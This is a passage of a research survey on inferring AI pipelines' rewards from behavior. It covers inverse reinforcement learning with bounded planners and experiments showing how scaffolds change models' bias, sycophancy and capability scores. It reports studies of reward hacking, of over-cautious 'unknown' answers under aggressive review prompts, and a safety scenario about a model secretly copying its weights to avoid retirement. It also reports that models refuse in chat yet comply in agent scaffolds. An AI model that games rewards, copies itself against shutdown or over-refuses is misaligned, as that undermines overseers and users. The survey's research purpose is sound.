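To recover the members' preferences, Chiappori and Ekeland assume only one thing about how the group decides, that its decisions are always Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. This assumption is weak for a couple who know each other well, but for a pipeline it excludes the structural errors we are interested in. If every component would prefer option A and the retriever drops it, the outcome is not Pareto efficient. The theory also relies on observing how purchases respond to prices and income, so a developer would need to vary tool costs and budgets.

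Research on games drops the assumption of efficiency and treats each component as responding to the others. Suppose a coder can submit a patch or ask for help, and the reward for asking is 0. The reward for submitting may be 2 if the reviewer approves and 0 if not, or it may be 1 regardless. If the reviewer approves half of all patches, both rewards average 1, so the coder behaves the same way under either. If the reviewer approves 90%, the averages are 1.8 and 1, and an observer can tell the two rewards apart from the coder's behavior.

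Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, calculate how much variation of this kind an observer needs. If there are M states and the other players have B possible combinations of actions, and the payoff may depend on all of these in any way, the observer needs at least

⌈(MB − 1)/(M − 1)⌉

different policies from the other players, where the brackets mean rounding up. The observer also needs at least two different sets of transition probabilities, because of potential shaping. With two states and a reviewer that can only approve or reject, this means three reviewer policies. Extra environments cannot replace a missing policy.

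An observer who sees the required number of policies may still have almost no information. Reviewers that approve 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of patches count as three policies. Liu and Lin show that if the differences between policies shrink by a factor of ten, the observer needs about 100 times as much data, or 10,000 times if the payoff depends on two other players jointly. They illustrate this with American airlines' decisions to enter routes, where one carrier, Southwest, was active in 95.4% of cases. Even the best-measured effect of a rival had an uncertainty interval several times wider than the range of observed behavior.

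Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader that commits to a policy and a follower that responds to it, such as rangers and a poacher. They prove that in some games, watching one fixed pair of policies cannot guarantee the leader a good strategy, even with unlimited data. They therefore have the leader choose policies that draw informative responses from the follower. The leader's loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of interactions, and no method can make it shrink much faster. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) instead returns the whole set of feasible rewards when its conditions for a unique answer fail.

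All of this work on games assumes that each component's choices reflect what the others actually do. A coder whose prompt never mentions the reviewer cannot adjust to a stricter one, so an observer cannot infer from its behavior how much it values approval. Liu and Lin also assume that the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random shocks to each player's choices. They further assume that these and the payoffs stay fixed while the other players' policies change, and that the shocks are independent between players. Independence is doubtful when the coder and the reviewer are two calls to the same language model, since they are likely to misread the same sentence in the same way.

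## Simulations with a known reward

In a simulation, an experimenter chooses a reward, writes a planner, generates behavior and checks whether an inference method recovers the reward. Nobody can run this check on a deployed pipeline, because its reward is unknown. Simulations can show how much less accurately a method recovers the reward when it treats systematic errors as noise, and how much a better model of the planner helps.

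### False beliefs and abandoned plans

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modeled agents that walk around a small grid looking for a restaurant. The agents may be wrong about which restaurants are open. They also discount hyperbolically, so a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the strength of the discounting. Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent abandon its plans. For example, a "naive" agent sets out for a vegetarian cafe without foreseeing that it will give in to a donut store on the way.

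Such a mistake can reveal a lot about the reward. Suppose k = 1 and walking carries no penalty. One donut store is 3 steps away in one direction and the cafe is 6 steps away in another, with a second donut store beside the route to the cafe. The agent sets out for the cafe only if a cafe meal divided by 7 is worth more than a donut divided by 4. Three steps later, the second store is 1 step away and the cafe is 3 steps away. The agent stops for a donut only if a donut divided by 2 is worth more than a cafe meal divided by 4. If the agent does both, a cafe meal must be worth between 1.75 and 2 donuts to it. If a perfect planner without discounting had walked to the cafe, we would know only that the meal is worth more than one donut.

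*Human irrationality* reports the same effect in simulations, where a biased agent can reveal more about its reward than an optimal one, but only to an observer who models the bias correctly. In our example, an observer who doesn't know k can fit any ratio between 1.5 and 3.

Evans and colleagues ran their method with the map and this family of planners to infer the agent's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together. In one test, the agent ended up at a donut store twice and at the cafe once. The method assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe, while a model without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for donuts.

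This test had no known true reward, so Evans and colleagues compared the answer with the judgments of 50 people. 54% of them thought the agent preferred the cafe, but the margin of error was 7 points, which doesn't rule out an even split. Human judgment would be an even weaker standard for a pipeline, because we are less familiar with a pipeline's errors than with temptation.

False beliefs create a different ambiguity. An agent that walks toward a closed noodle shop and then eats at the cafe may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, or it may have taken the long way round to avoid the donuts. If it knew about the closure, its behavior reveals nothing about how much it likes noodles. The log of a pipeline with an outdated file index could be ambiguous in the same way.

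### Routines and limited search

Planners that rely on routines or stop searching early are closer to a pipeline. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* simulates a taxi driver on a 5 × 5 grid. The driver loses 1 point for each move, except moves into up to five special cells, which the observer has to identify. This gives about 6.7 million candidate rewards. The driver is noisily rational, but chooses among whole routines, such as driving to a familiar cell, as well as single moves.

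The observer knew β and knew that the driver had at most three routines, each ending at one of 16 cells. After five trips, a method that allowed for routines gave the true reward a probability of 0.55. Standard Bayesian IRL, which assumes that the driver chooses one move at a time, gave it less than 0.03. In a simpler version, where the first method was given the routines, the probability that the standard method assigned to the true reward fell with each trip, the same false confidence as in the retriever example.

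A worker call that carries out a whole subtask resembles one of these routines. But the number of ways to divide a log into routines can grow exponentially, and the paper's method of searching them does not scale far beyond the taxi grid.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) simulated agents that search for a plan until a random budget runs out, carry out the best partial plan found, and then search again. In one puzzle, the agent needs keys to reach one of three gems. It may waste its first key on a nearby door and never get the gem it wants. Even from such a failure, the paper's goal inference method could identify which gem the agent wanted.

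They compared their method with Bayesian IRL based on noisy rationality. Both methods had a list of possible goals and a model of the environment, and the limited-search method also had the correct planner settings. The test paths included optimal and suboptimal ones. After three quarters of each path, the results were:

| Task | Possible goals | Right goal ranked first: limited search | Right goal ranked first: noisy rationality | Probability of right goal: limited search | Probability of right goal: noisy rationality |
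|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 86% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 96% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Attacks on servers | 20 | 87% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.53 |

Noisy rationality ranked the right goal first more often in all four tasks, even though it assumes the wrong planner for the suboptimal paths. The comparison favors it, because this version was given the full paths in advance and used them to decide which states to compute. Without the paths in advance, it did much worse in the three larger tasks, mainly because its calculations did not converge.

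Still, the result limits the case against noisy rationality. An observer who assumes the wrong planner may be able to pick the right goal from a short list of very different ones. The assumption failed on the taxi driver's reward, where the observer had millions of similar candidates. We should therefore expect it to work better for telling whether a pipeline was fixing a bug or writing documentation than for inferring how the pipeline weighs speed against correctness.

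The limited-search method was also sensitive to some details of the planner. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues changed how the simulated agent estimated its distance from the goal, accuracy in the block task fell from 87% to 43%. They attribute such drops partly to the agent behaving more randomly. When the agent planned better than the method assumed, accuracy sometimes rose.

### Inferring how far an agent looks ahead

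An observer can also try to infer the limit itself. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) placed agents in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The researchers built into their method how the agents searched and how they estimated the value of a position, then used it to infer the rewards and the search depths.

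A search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19 on the way, so a single search gives the prediction for every depth. This is faster than searching to each depth separately, and it works for any "anytime" algorithm, which can stop at any point and return its best answer so far.

The method recovered the depths almost perfectly. It predicted the agent's next move 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a noisily rational model. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors come entirely from the inferred rewards, but some must come from the agents' use of a softmax to choose moves, since even the true model can't predict a random choice every time. If the other errors do come from the inferred rewards, the method found the agents' limits more accurately than their goals.

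Fitting the noisily rational model gave about the same β for all five agents. So β may not measure an agent's computational limit, even when that is its only systematic limit. Under the softmax, the probability of an error depends on how much reward it loses, whereas a shallow search fails when a good exit is hard to find.

A pipeline's step limit might fit this method. If the model doesn't know the limit, a run that stops after 10 steps is the same as the first 10 steps of a run that stops after 20. Losing an instruction in compaction is different, because it changes the problem the model is working on.

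### Simulated agents and people

In these simulations, the experimenters wrote the planner and chose the family of planners the method could consider. A good score shows that the method can find the right planner within the right family, but it can't show that a real agent's planner belongs to that family, which is the assumption in dispute.

Three of the papers also tested their methods on people, whose planning the researchers had not programmed. After observing three quarters of each path, the method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% in the block task. The other two papers each compared their method with a rival model on human behavior, and the gains over that model were much smaller than in simulation.

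| Planner model | Behavior generated by the assumed planner | Human behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Routines | Taxi: probability of true reward 0.55, against less than 0.03 | Wikispeedia: 66% correct, against 62% |
| Limited search | Mazes: 44% of next moves correct, against 20% | Chess: 44.2% of next moves correct, against 43.8% |

In Wikispeedia, players click from one Wikipedia article to an assigned target article, so the true goal is known. The method had to pick the target from two articles after the first few clicks, so guessing would be right half the time. In chess, Jacob and colleagues assumed that players want to win, and the model they compared theirs with also searched ahead, so the small gain is weak evidence about inferring rewards. They did find that the inferred budget rose with players' skill and with the time available per move.

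These comparisons use different tasks and measures, so we can't calculate how much of an advantage disappears outside the simulation. But they are a reason not to assume the simulated gains would hold in pipelines. None of the simulated planners loses an instruction or merges several workers' answers, as a pipeline can.

### Learning the planner

Another approach is to learn the planner from data instead of writing it down. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, using a neural network as the planner. An unrestricted planner can make any reward fit the behavior, so they needed further assumptions and tested two sets of them.

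Both sets assume that the agent plans the same way across many gridworlds. The first also assumes that the observer knows the reward in some of them. The network learns the planner from those gridworlds, and the observer uses the learned planner to infer the rewards in the others. The second also assumes that the agent is close to optimal. The network starts by imitating an optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

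Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network only approximated an exact planner, and the loss from this approximation was larger than the gain from learning the bias.

Developers could try the first set of assumptions on a pipeline by giving it many tasks with stated goals. They would have to assume that the pipeline pursues those goals and that the scaffold handles test tasks the same way as real ones. The second assumption did not hold for Yue's test inbox.

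### Demonstrators who lack a tool

Kim and colleagues' method assumes only a limit on how far each agent falls short of optimal, so it does not need a model of the planner. They tested it on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that can shorten the route to a target. In the harder test, each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal. This is close to a structural error, because the other portals never enter the demonstrator's plan.

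They measured the error of each inferred reward by how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy under that reward, so 0 is a perfect score. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, their method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The error of a maximum-entropy method, which treats mistakes as noise, barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550.

The improvement depended on the demonstrators having different gaps in their knowledge. Twenty copies of a pipeline whose retriever always drops the same option would not produce it. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the limit on each demonstrator's shortfall may be unknown in practice.

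They ran a similar test on arithmetic problems with five tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use one tool and made a dummy call whenever the problem required another. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers. It scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy version, which is worse than guessing. Whichever tool a problem requires, four of the five demonstrators make a dummy call, so a method that rewards frequent actions learns to score the dummy call above the correct one.

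### Language models trained on a known reward

Researchers have also applied IRL to language models whose training reward they knew. The models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually trained on human ratings.

In an early example, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to avoid toxic language. They then looked for a reward that scored each trained model's output above the original model's. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or harmless with 84% and 89% accuracy.

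That is a weaker result than recovering the training reward. The method received pairs in which the trained model's text was the harmless example and the original model's text was the toxic one, so the direction of the preference was part of the input. The accuracy was also slightly higher than the true reward model's, so it measures agreement with the toxicity labels rather than with the reward used in training. For the smaller model, several recovered rewards classified text about equally well but scored it quite differently. Some penalized toxic text heavily, while others mostly rewarded harmless text, which Joselowitz and colleagues interpret as the familiar ambiguity of IRL.

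Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, made a closer comparison with the true reward. They wanted to detect reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted, for instance by padding its answers. They trained Llama-2-7B on five known reward models and tried to recover each one from samples of the model's responses before and after training. Their method assumes that

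π_after(y | x) is proportional to π_before(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β)

for a prompt x and a response y. Here a higher β keeps the trained model closer to the original.

This assumption has a better basis than most because standard RLHF maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, and the exact solution has this form. Knowledge of the planner therefore comes from how the model was trained rather than from its behavior. But adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the solution, so the method can only compare responses to the same prompt.

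The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, where 1 means the same order. When Beigi and colleagues trained new models on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new models' responses to those of the original trained models in 46% to 49% of comparisons.

To detect hacking, they divided the recovered reward into features and looked for those that were unusually strong in responses known to be hacked. A score based on these features ranked a hacked response above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time. The method needed roughly 100 to 500 labeled examples of hacking, so people still had to decide what counted as hacking.

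These experiments study a model on its own. Comparing two models could also help with a pipeline, because the same scaffold can run both. In the retriever example, suppose the original model picks at random from whatever shortlist it receives, so it chooses A 10% of the time and B and C 45% each. The trained model chooses them 16%, 61% and 23% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of each option's trained frequency to its original frequency is 0.17 higher for A than for B, and 0.99 higher for B than for C, which is the right order. The trained model's choices alone would rank A last.

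The retriever affects both models, so its bias partly cancels. If A were worth 1.1 instead of 2, the same calculation would wrongly rank B first.

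## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Researchers run one model on the same tasks through different scaffolds to find out how much of a pipeline's apparent character comes from its code. In the formula for a pipeline's policy, this keeps the model m fixed and changes c, the code that builds the model's input, and e, the code that turns its answer into an action. If the pipeline seems more biased or less able under one scaffold, the model's weights can't explain the difference, because they are the same in every run.

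### Six models and three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran one of the largest experiments of this kind. He gave 2,617 test items to the February 2026 versions of six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds. He preregistered his hypotheses, and 60,112 scored responses remained after exclusions.

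The items came from four benchmarks:

- BBQ (800 multiple-choice questions) tests for social bias. Some of its passages don't contain the answer, and the model should then choose "unknown".
- TruthfulQA (817 multiple-choice questions) tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- A sycophancy set (500 multiple-choice questions) presents a user with strong opinions and tests whether the model picks the answer that user would like.
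- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 requests) test whether a model refuses when it should. It should answer 375 of the requests and refuse 125.

In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second call to the same model criticizes the first answer, which the model may then revise once. In map-reduce, one call splits the question into sub-questions, worker calls answer these separately, and a last call combines their answers into a final choice.

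| Scaffold | Safe responses | Change from direct calls | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct calls) | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | −8.1 to −6.4 |

A "safe" response means something different on each benchmark, so these averages are only a rough index. Under map-reduce, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, while scores on the refusal benchmark rose by 8.4 points. The averages also hide large differences between models. Opus 4.6 lost 15.5 points under map-reduce and DeepSeek lost 15.1, but Llama 4 and Gemini each gained just under 1 point.

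Gringras built his test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing. When he left Opus out, map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points.

### The missing answer options

Most of the map-reduce workers did not receive the answer options. Gringras recorded the inputs to 723 calls in 150 map-reduce runs. The call that split up the question received answer options in 75 of the runs. The first worker received them in none of the 150 runs, the second in 3 of 148 and the third in 5 of 125. The last call received the full question with the options, but it had to choose between them using answers to different questions.

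Unlike the selector in the retriever example, which never saw the best option, the final call here could still pick any option. An observer who logged only the questions and final choices would find nothing missing, and could easily attribute the scaffold's effect to the model. On BBQ questions without enough information, for instance, DeepSeek chose a biased answer 2.7% of the time when called directly and 28.9% of the time under map-reduce. A reward fitted to the map-reduce choices would suggest that DeepSeek has a much stronger preference for biased answers than one fitted to the direct calls.

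Gringras then restored the options by adding them to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them, and ran five models on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions.

| Model | Safe out of 200: direct | Safe out of 200: map-reduce | Safe out of 200: options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
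| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For Opus, nearly all of the decline disappeared. The other recoveries are less certain, since the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%. Gringras also notes that the new instruction may itself have had an effect, so we can't attribute all of the recovery to the options.

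Two other comparisons suggest that losing information hurts accuracy more than adding steps does. In an experiment with five models, three workers each received the whole question, and a fourth call combined their answers. This scaffold answered 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice items correctly, the same number as direct calls. In a small test with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce lost 28 points, while a version from the software library LangChain, whose workers also see the original question, lost 4.

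### Opposite effects on the same questions

Gringras did not include the sycophancy items in the test that restored the options, so that test can't explain the sycophancy results. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but it moved two models a long way in opposite directions. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user. Gemini is missing because the provider served a different version of it for these items.

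| Model | Direct | Map-reduce, all items | Map-reduce, user's views absent from sub-questions | Map-reduce, user's views present in sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | 46.0% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | 34.8% | 27.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 12.4% |

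Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Opus was the least sycophantic of the five models with direct calls, but only the third least sycophantic under map-reduce.

The last two columns come from an analysis that Gringras added after seeing the results. He searched the sub-questions for mentions of the user's politics, values or stated opinions. Opus behaved much as it did in direct calls when these mentions were absent, and agreed with the user far more often when they were present. Llama 4 behaved as it did in direct calls when the mentions were present, and agreed far less often when they were absent.

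So the same code may have removed a pressure that strongly affects Llama 4 and repeated one that Opus otherwise partly resists. This is only a possible explanation, because the models wrote the sub-questions themselves and may have mentioned the user's views mostly on items where they would have agreed with the user anyway. The final call also included the user's views in every case.

Whatever the mechanism, an observer can't correct for this scaffold by subtracting a fixed amount. Subtracting the average effect of 0.4 points would leave an error of about 17 points for Opus and 18 for Llama 4.

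### How little the other scaffolds changed

Most of what Gringras tested made little difference. He had decided in advance to treat an effect of less than 2 points in either direction as negligible, and the pooled scores ruled out a larger effect for both ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold. This is a stronger result than failing to find an effect. Scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

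Similarly, in a control experiment with 500 factual questions about AI, no scaffold made any of the six models significantly worse. A developer who adds a critic or a simple tool loop to a model therefore has some reason to expect similar average scores on tests like these.

The 0.5% figure may sound more reassuring than it should. The safety of a single response varies so much from item to item under any scaffold that a 7-point drop in one condition out of four accounts for little of the total variance. The variance of the four pooled rates is about 0.0009, and the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with an average of 73.65% is about 0.194, so the scaffold explains roughly 0.4% of the variance. The small percentage is therefore consistent with the 7.3-point drop. Opposite changes, such as those of Opus and Llama 4 on sycophancy, also cancel out in this figure.

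The equivalence holds for the pooled scores, but only 4 of the 12 comparisons of one scaffold with direct calls on one benchmark passed the 2-point test. The multi-agent scaffold raised scores on TruthfulQA by 4.1 points. On BBQ questions whose passages contain the answer, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%.

ReAct had little opportunity to change anything because it called the model again only after the model had used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the runs where this was tracked. The other runs were close to direct calls with a different prompt. Gringras warns that the result may not carry over to agents that retrieve outside information.

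Two policies can also differ when their average scores are nearly the same. On the factual questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.8 points, yet 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Some of those answers might also have switched between two direct runs.

### The wording inside the scaffold

The model kept the options under the multi-agent scaffold, so missing options can't explain the drop in BBQ accuracy. Gringras suspected the critic's instructions and compared three chains that each made the same four calls but asked for a minimal, moderate or aggressive review. The minimal chain changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The aggressive chain, which told the model to look hard for bias, lowered accuracy in all six models, from 2.3 points for Opus to 22 points for Mistral.

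Much of this loss came from excessive caution. When the passage contained the answer, the models chose "unknown" 9.4% of the time without a review and 31.6% with the aggressive one. A similar review for misconceptions raised all six models' scores on TruthfulQA. Gringras only describes these results and did not run the statistical tests he had registered for them.

An observer who didn't know about the review prompt could conclude from Mistral's answers that it strongly dislikes committing itself, while someone who knew about the prompt could say the same answers show Mistral following instructions.

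The form of the question also affects the results. In a smaller experiment, Gringras compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same items. On 70 sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 resisted the user more often than Opus in multiple-choice form, 57.1% to 42.1%, but Opus resisted more often in open-ended form, 75.0% to 60.0%. Software scored the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of the reversal may come from the scoring.

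The scoring method alone can create an apparent effect. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by keyword, and by that measure one scaffold effect on DeepSeek was a drop of 14.2 points. When a language model judged refusals instead, the same effect was a rise of 3.6 points.

### Apparent ability on general tasks

Scaffolds also change how capable a model looks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The models ran in three scaffolds: ReAct, one with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and one that writes a complete plan before carrying it out. Each model had three attempts at 139 questions from the two easier levels.

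The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder of these levels.

| Model | All runs | Without runs hit by a provider error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

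The two columns differ because Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own software library couldn't read, which made the run fail. This happened mostly in the two scaffolds with a planning step. Counting the failed runs as wrong answers makes those scaffolds look worse than they were and halves the gap for Opus.

The scaffolds behind the 28-point gap differed in their tools as well as their structure. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Opus did about equally well in those two, so the tools may account for much of its gap. Haiku's results on the easier questions give cleaner evidence that structure matters. Planning everything in advance cut its accuracy to 22.6%, clearly below its result in the three-role scaffold, which had the same tools.

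Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. With the failed runs excluded, this held within the Claude family on the easier questions, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions Opus had the largest gap of all, so we can't assume that dependence on the scaffold will disappear as models improve.

The logs also differed greatly between scaffolds. On the harder questions, agents averaged 22.0 tool calls under ReAct, 8.8 with three roles and 6.4 with a plan written in advance. Someone who inferred a reward from these logs might conclude that the ReAct agents enjoy using tools or care more about being thorough, even though the same five models ran in all three scaffolds.

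Earlier results are mixed. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of coding tasks with little effort to elicit its best performance, and 62.2% with more effort. He also cites Ndzomga, who compared 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the ranking of agents stable. It may therefore be easier for an observer to tell which agent is better than to tell how good it is.

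Guo and colleagues argue that performance is a property of the model and scaffold together, and add that developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools and check their own work. This makes experiments that hold the model fixed harder to interpret. A model trained with one scaffold may do badly in another because the new scaffold is unfamiliar, even if it is well designed.

### From a model's answers to an agent's actions

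Many safety tests describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. These tests rely on the assumption that the model's responses carry over to its behavior in real situations when it runs inside a scaffold. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) calls this assumption scaffold-generalization.

One example of the difficulty involves a model at an AI company. In the questionnaire version, the model reads in a short text that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it will. An agent in that position would instead receive office chat about lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email about a new model version. It would have to work out for itself that it was about to be replaced, and nobody would suggest copying as an option.

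The agent acts through tools and can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. It adapts to feedback after each step, while a questionnaire usually ends after one answer. Its scaffold gives it memory and prompts it to plan, which changes how it reaches a decision.

The most direct evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry out the same requests inside an agent scaffold. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who applied standard safety training to a misaligned model and found that it then behaved well in chat tests but not on agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and consider the question open.

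Gringras tests only part of this assumption. His agents still answered questionnaire items, so his experiment changed how the model processed a question without putting it in a real situation. If anything, this makes the changes he found more striking, but it also means his two near-zero results provide little support for scaffold-generalization.

If the assumption failed, we still wouldn't know which behavior reflects the model's goals. A model that refuses in chat and complies as an agent may care about harm but fail to recognize it when the request arrives in pieces. Or it may have learned only to refuse in chats. We can't distinguish these explanations from the two behaviors alone.

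### Bias, variance and a fixed truncation rule

To measure how consistent a model's errors are, Hägele and colleagues use their split into squared bias and variance:

error = bias² + variance

For multiple-choice questions, let f be the probabilities that the model gives to the options in one run, let y put all the probability on the correct option, and let f̄ be the average prediction, which they get by averaging the log probabilities over runs and rescaling so that the result adds up to 1. The split is then

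E[CE(y, f)] = KL(y ‖ f̄) + E[KL(f̄ ‖ f)]

CE is the cross-entropy, here the negative log probability of the correct answer, and KL is the same divergence that Hong and colleagues used. The first term on the right is the squared bias, the distance from the correct answer to the average prediction. The second is the variance, the typical distance from the average prediction to a single run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

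error-incoherence = total variance / total error

with both totals taken over all questions. At 0, the model makes the same errors every time. At 1, its errors are pure inconsistency.

Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning goes with a larger share of variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all now more than a year old, on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the finding, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but considerably less consistent.

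Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were just as inconsistent or more so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a mathematical function, and found that bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

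This conclusion depends on interpreting bias as pursuit of a wrong goal. They did not test a pipeline with a scaffold fault, but we can apply their formula to one to see how it would score.

Suppose a coding pipeline receives a bug report with ten requirements, each with its own test. The scaffold cuts the report off at a fixed length, which always removes the last two requirements. The model correctly implements everything it reads, so every run passes the same eight tests and fails the same two.

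For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues record a 1 for each test passed and a 0 for each test failed, and measure the average squared distance from all ones. If a test passes with probability p, it contributes (1 − p)² to the squared bias and p(1 − p) to the variance, before averaging over the tests. If two tests out of ten always fail and the other eight always pass, the squared bias is 0.2 and the variance is 0. Error-incoherence is therefore 0, as it would be for an agent that deliberately left out the features those two tests check every time.

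The same rule can also count as variance. If other text of varying length shares the space, the limit may cut off the two requirements in only half the runs. Each of the two tests then passes half the time, the squared bias and the variance are both 0.05, and error-incoherence is 0.5. If the requirements are always missing but the model guesses them correctly in 30% of runs, error-incoherence is 0.3. A fixed truncation rule counts as pure bias only if it cuts off the requirements in every run and the model responds to the shortened text the same way each time.

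Scaffold faults of this kind could help make long agent runs inconsistent, since a memory limit is more likely to take effect in a longer run. They can't explain the whole trend, because Hägele and colleagues also found it on multiple-choice questions, where the model works without tools.

### Inferring a reward from two scaffolds

In theory, observing an agent in two environments can reveal its reward. We can try the same with two scaffolds, using Gringras's sycophancy scores. We treat each item as a choice between agreeing with the user and resisting, count every response that does not resist as agreement, and assume noisy rationality with β = 1. The difference in reward between the two choices is then the logarithm of the odds.

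| Data used | Opus 4.6: value of agreeing over resisting | Llama 4: value of agreeing over resisting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 0.04 | 2.09 |
| Map-reduce | 0.74 | 0.86 |

We would conclude from the direct calls that agreeing with users has a large weight in Llama 4's reward and hardly any in Opus's, but from the map-reduce runs that the two weights are almost equal.

We can't settle this by treating the direct calls as the true measurement, because a direct call also has a system prompt, a list of options and a description of the user, and nobody has shown that this arrangement reveals a model's goals better than another. Two accounts fit both rows. Llama 4 may have the goal of pleasing the user and act on it less often when map-reduce keeps the user's opinions from its workers, or it may have no such goal and repeat opinions that appear prominently in its input.

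Cao and colleagues' result for two environments doesn't apply here, because it requires a fixed planner and a new scaffold changes the planner. If we assume nothing about how each scaffold turns a reward into behavior, any reward fits the behavior under both scaffolds, and each additional scaffold would only add another unknown planner.

Changing the scaffold can still refute an explanation that makes a definite claim about the code. With the options restored, Opus recovered 29 of the 32 answers it had lost on BBQ and TruthfulQA, even though it still worked through subtasks. This refutes the explanation that Opus has a hidden preference for false or biased answers that appears whenever it works through subtasks, regardless of what its workers can read. Llama 4 recovered none of its 15 lost answers, but that doesn't show it prefers wrong answers. It may use the options poorly when they come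 with a sub-question, or lose something else when the first call splits the question up.

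## Records of running pipelines: attributing failures and motives

Developers can't run a controlled experiment on every failure, so they usually begin with the execution log. They have to find the component that caused a failure before they can say whether the failure came from a fault or a goal. Finding that component is hard for people, and language models do it badly.

### The responsible agent and the step

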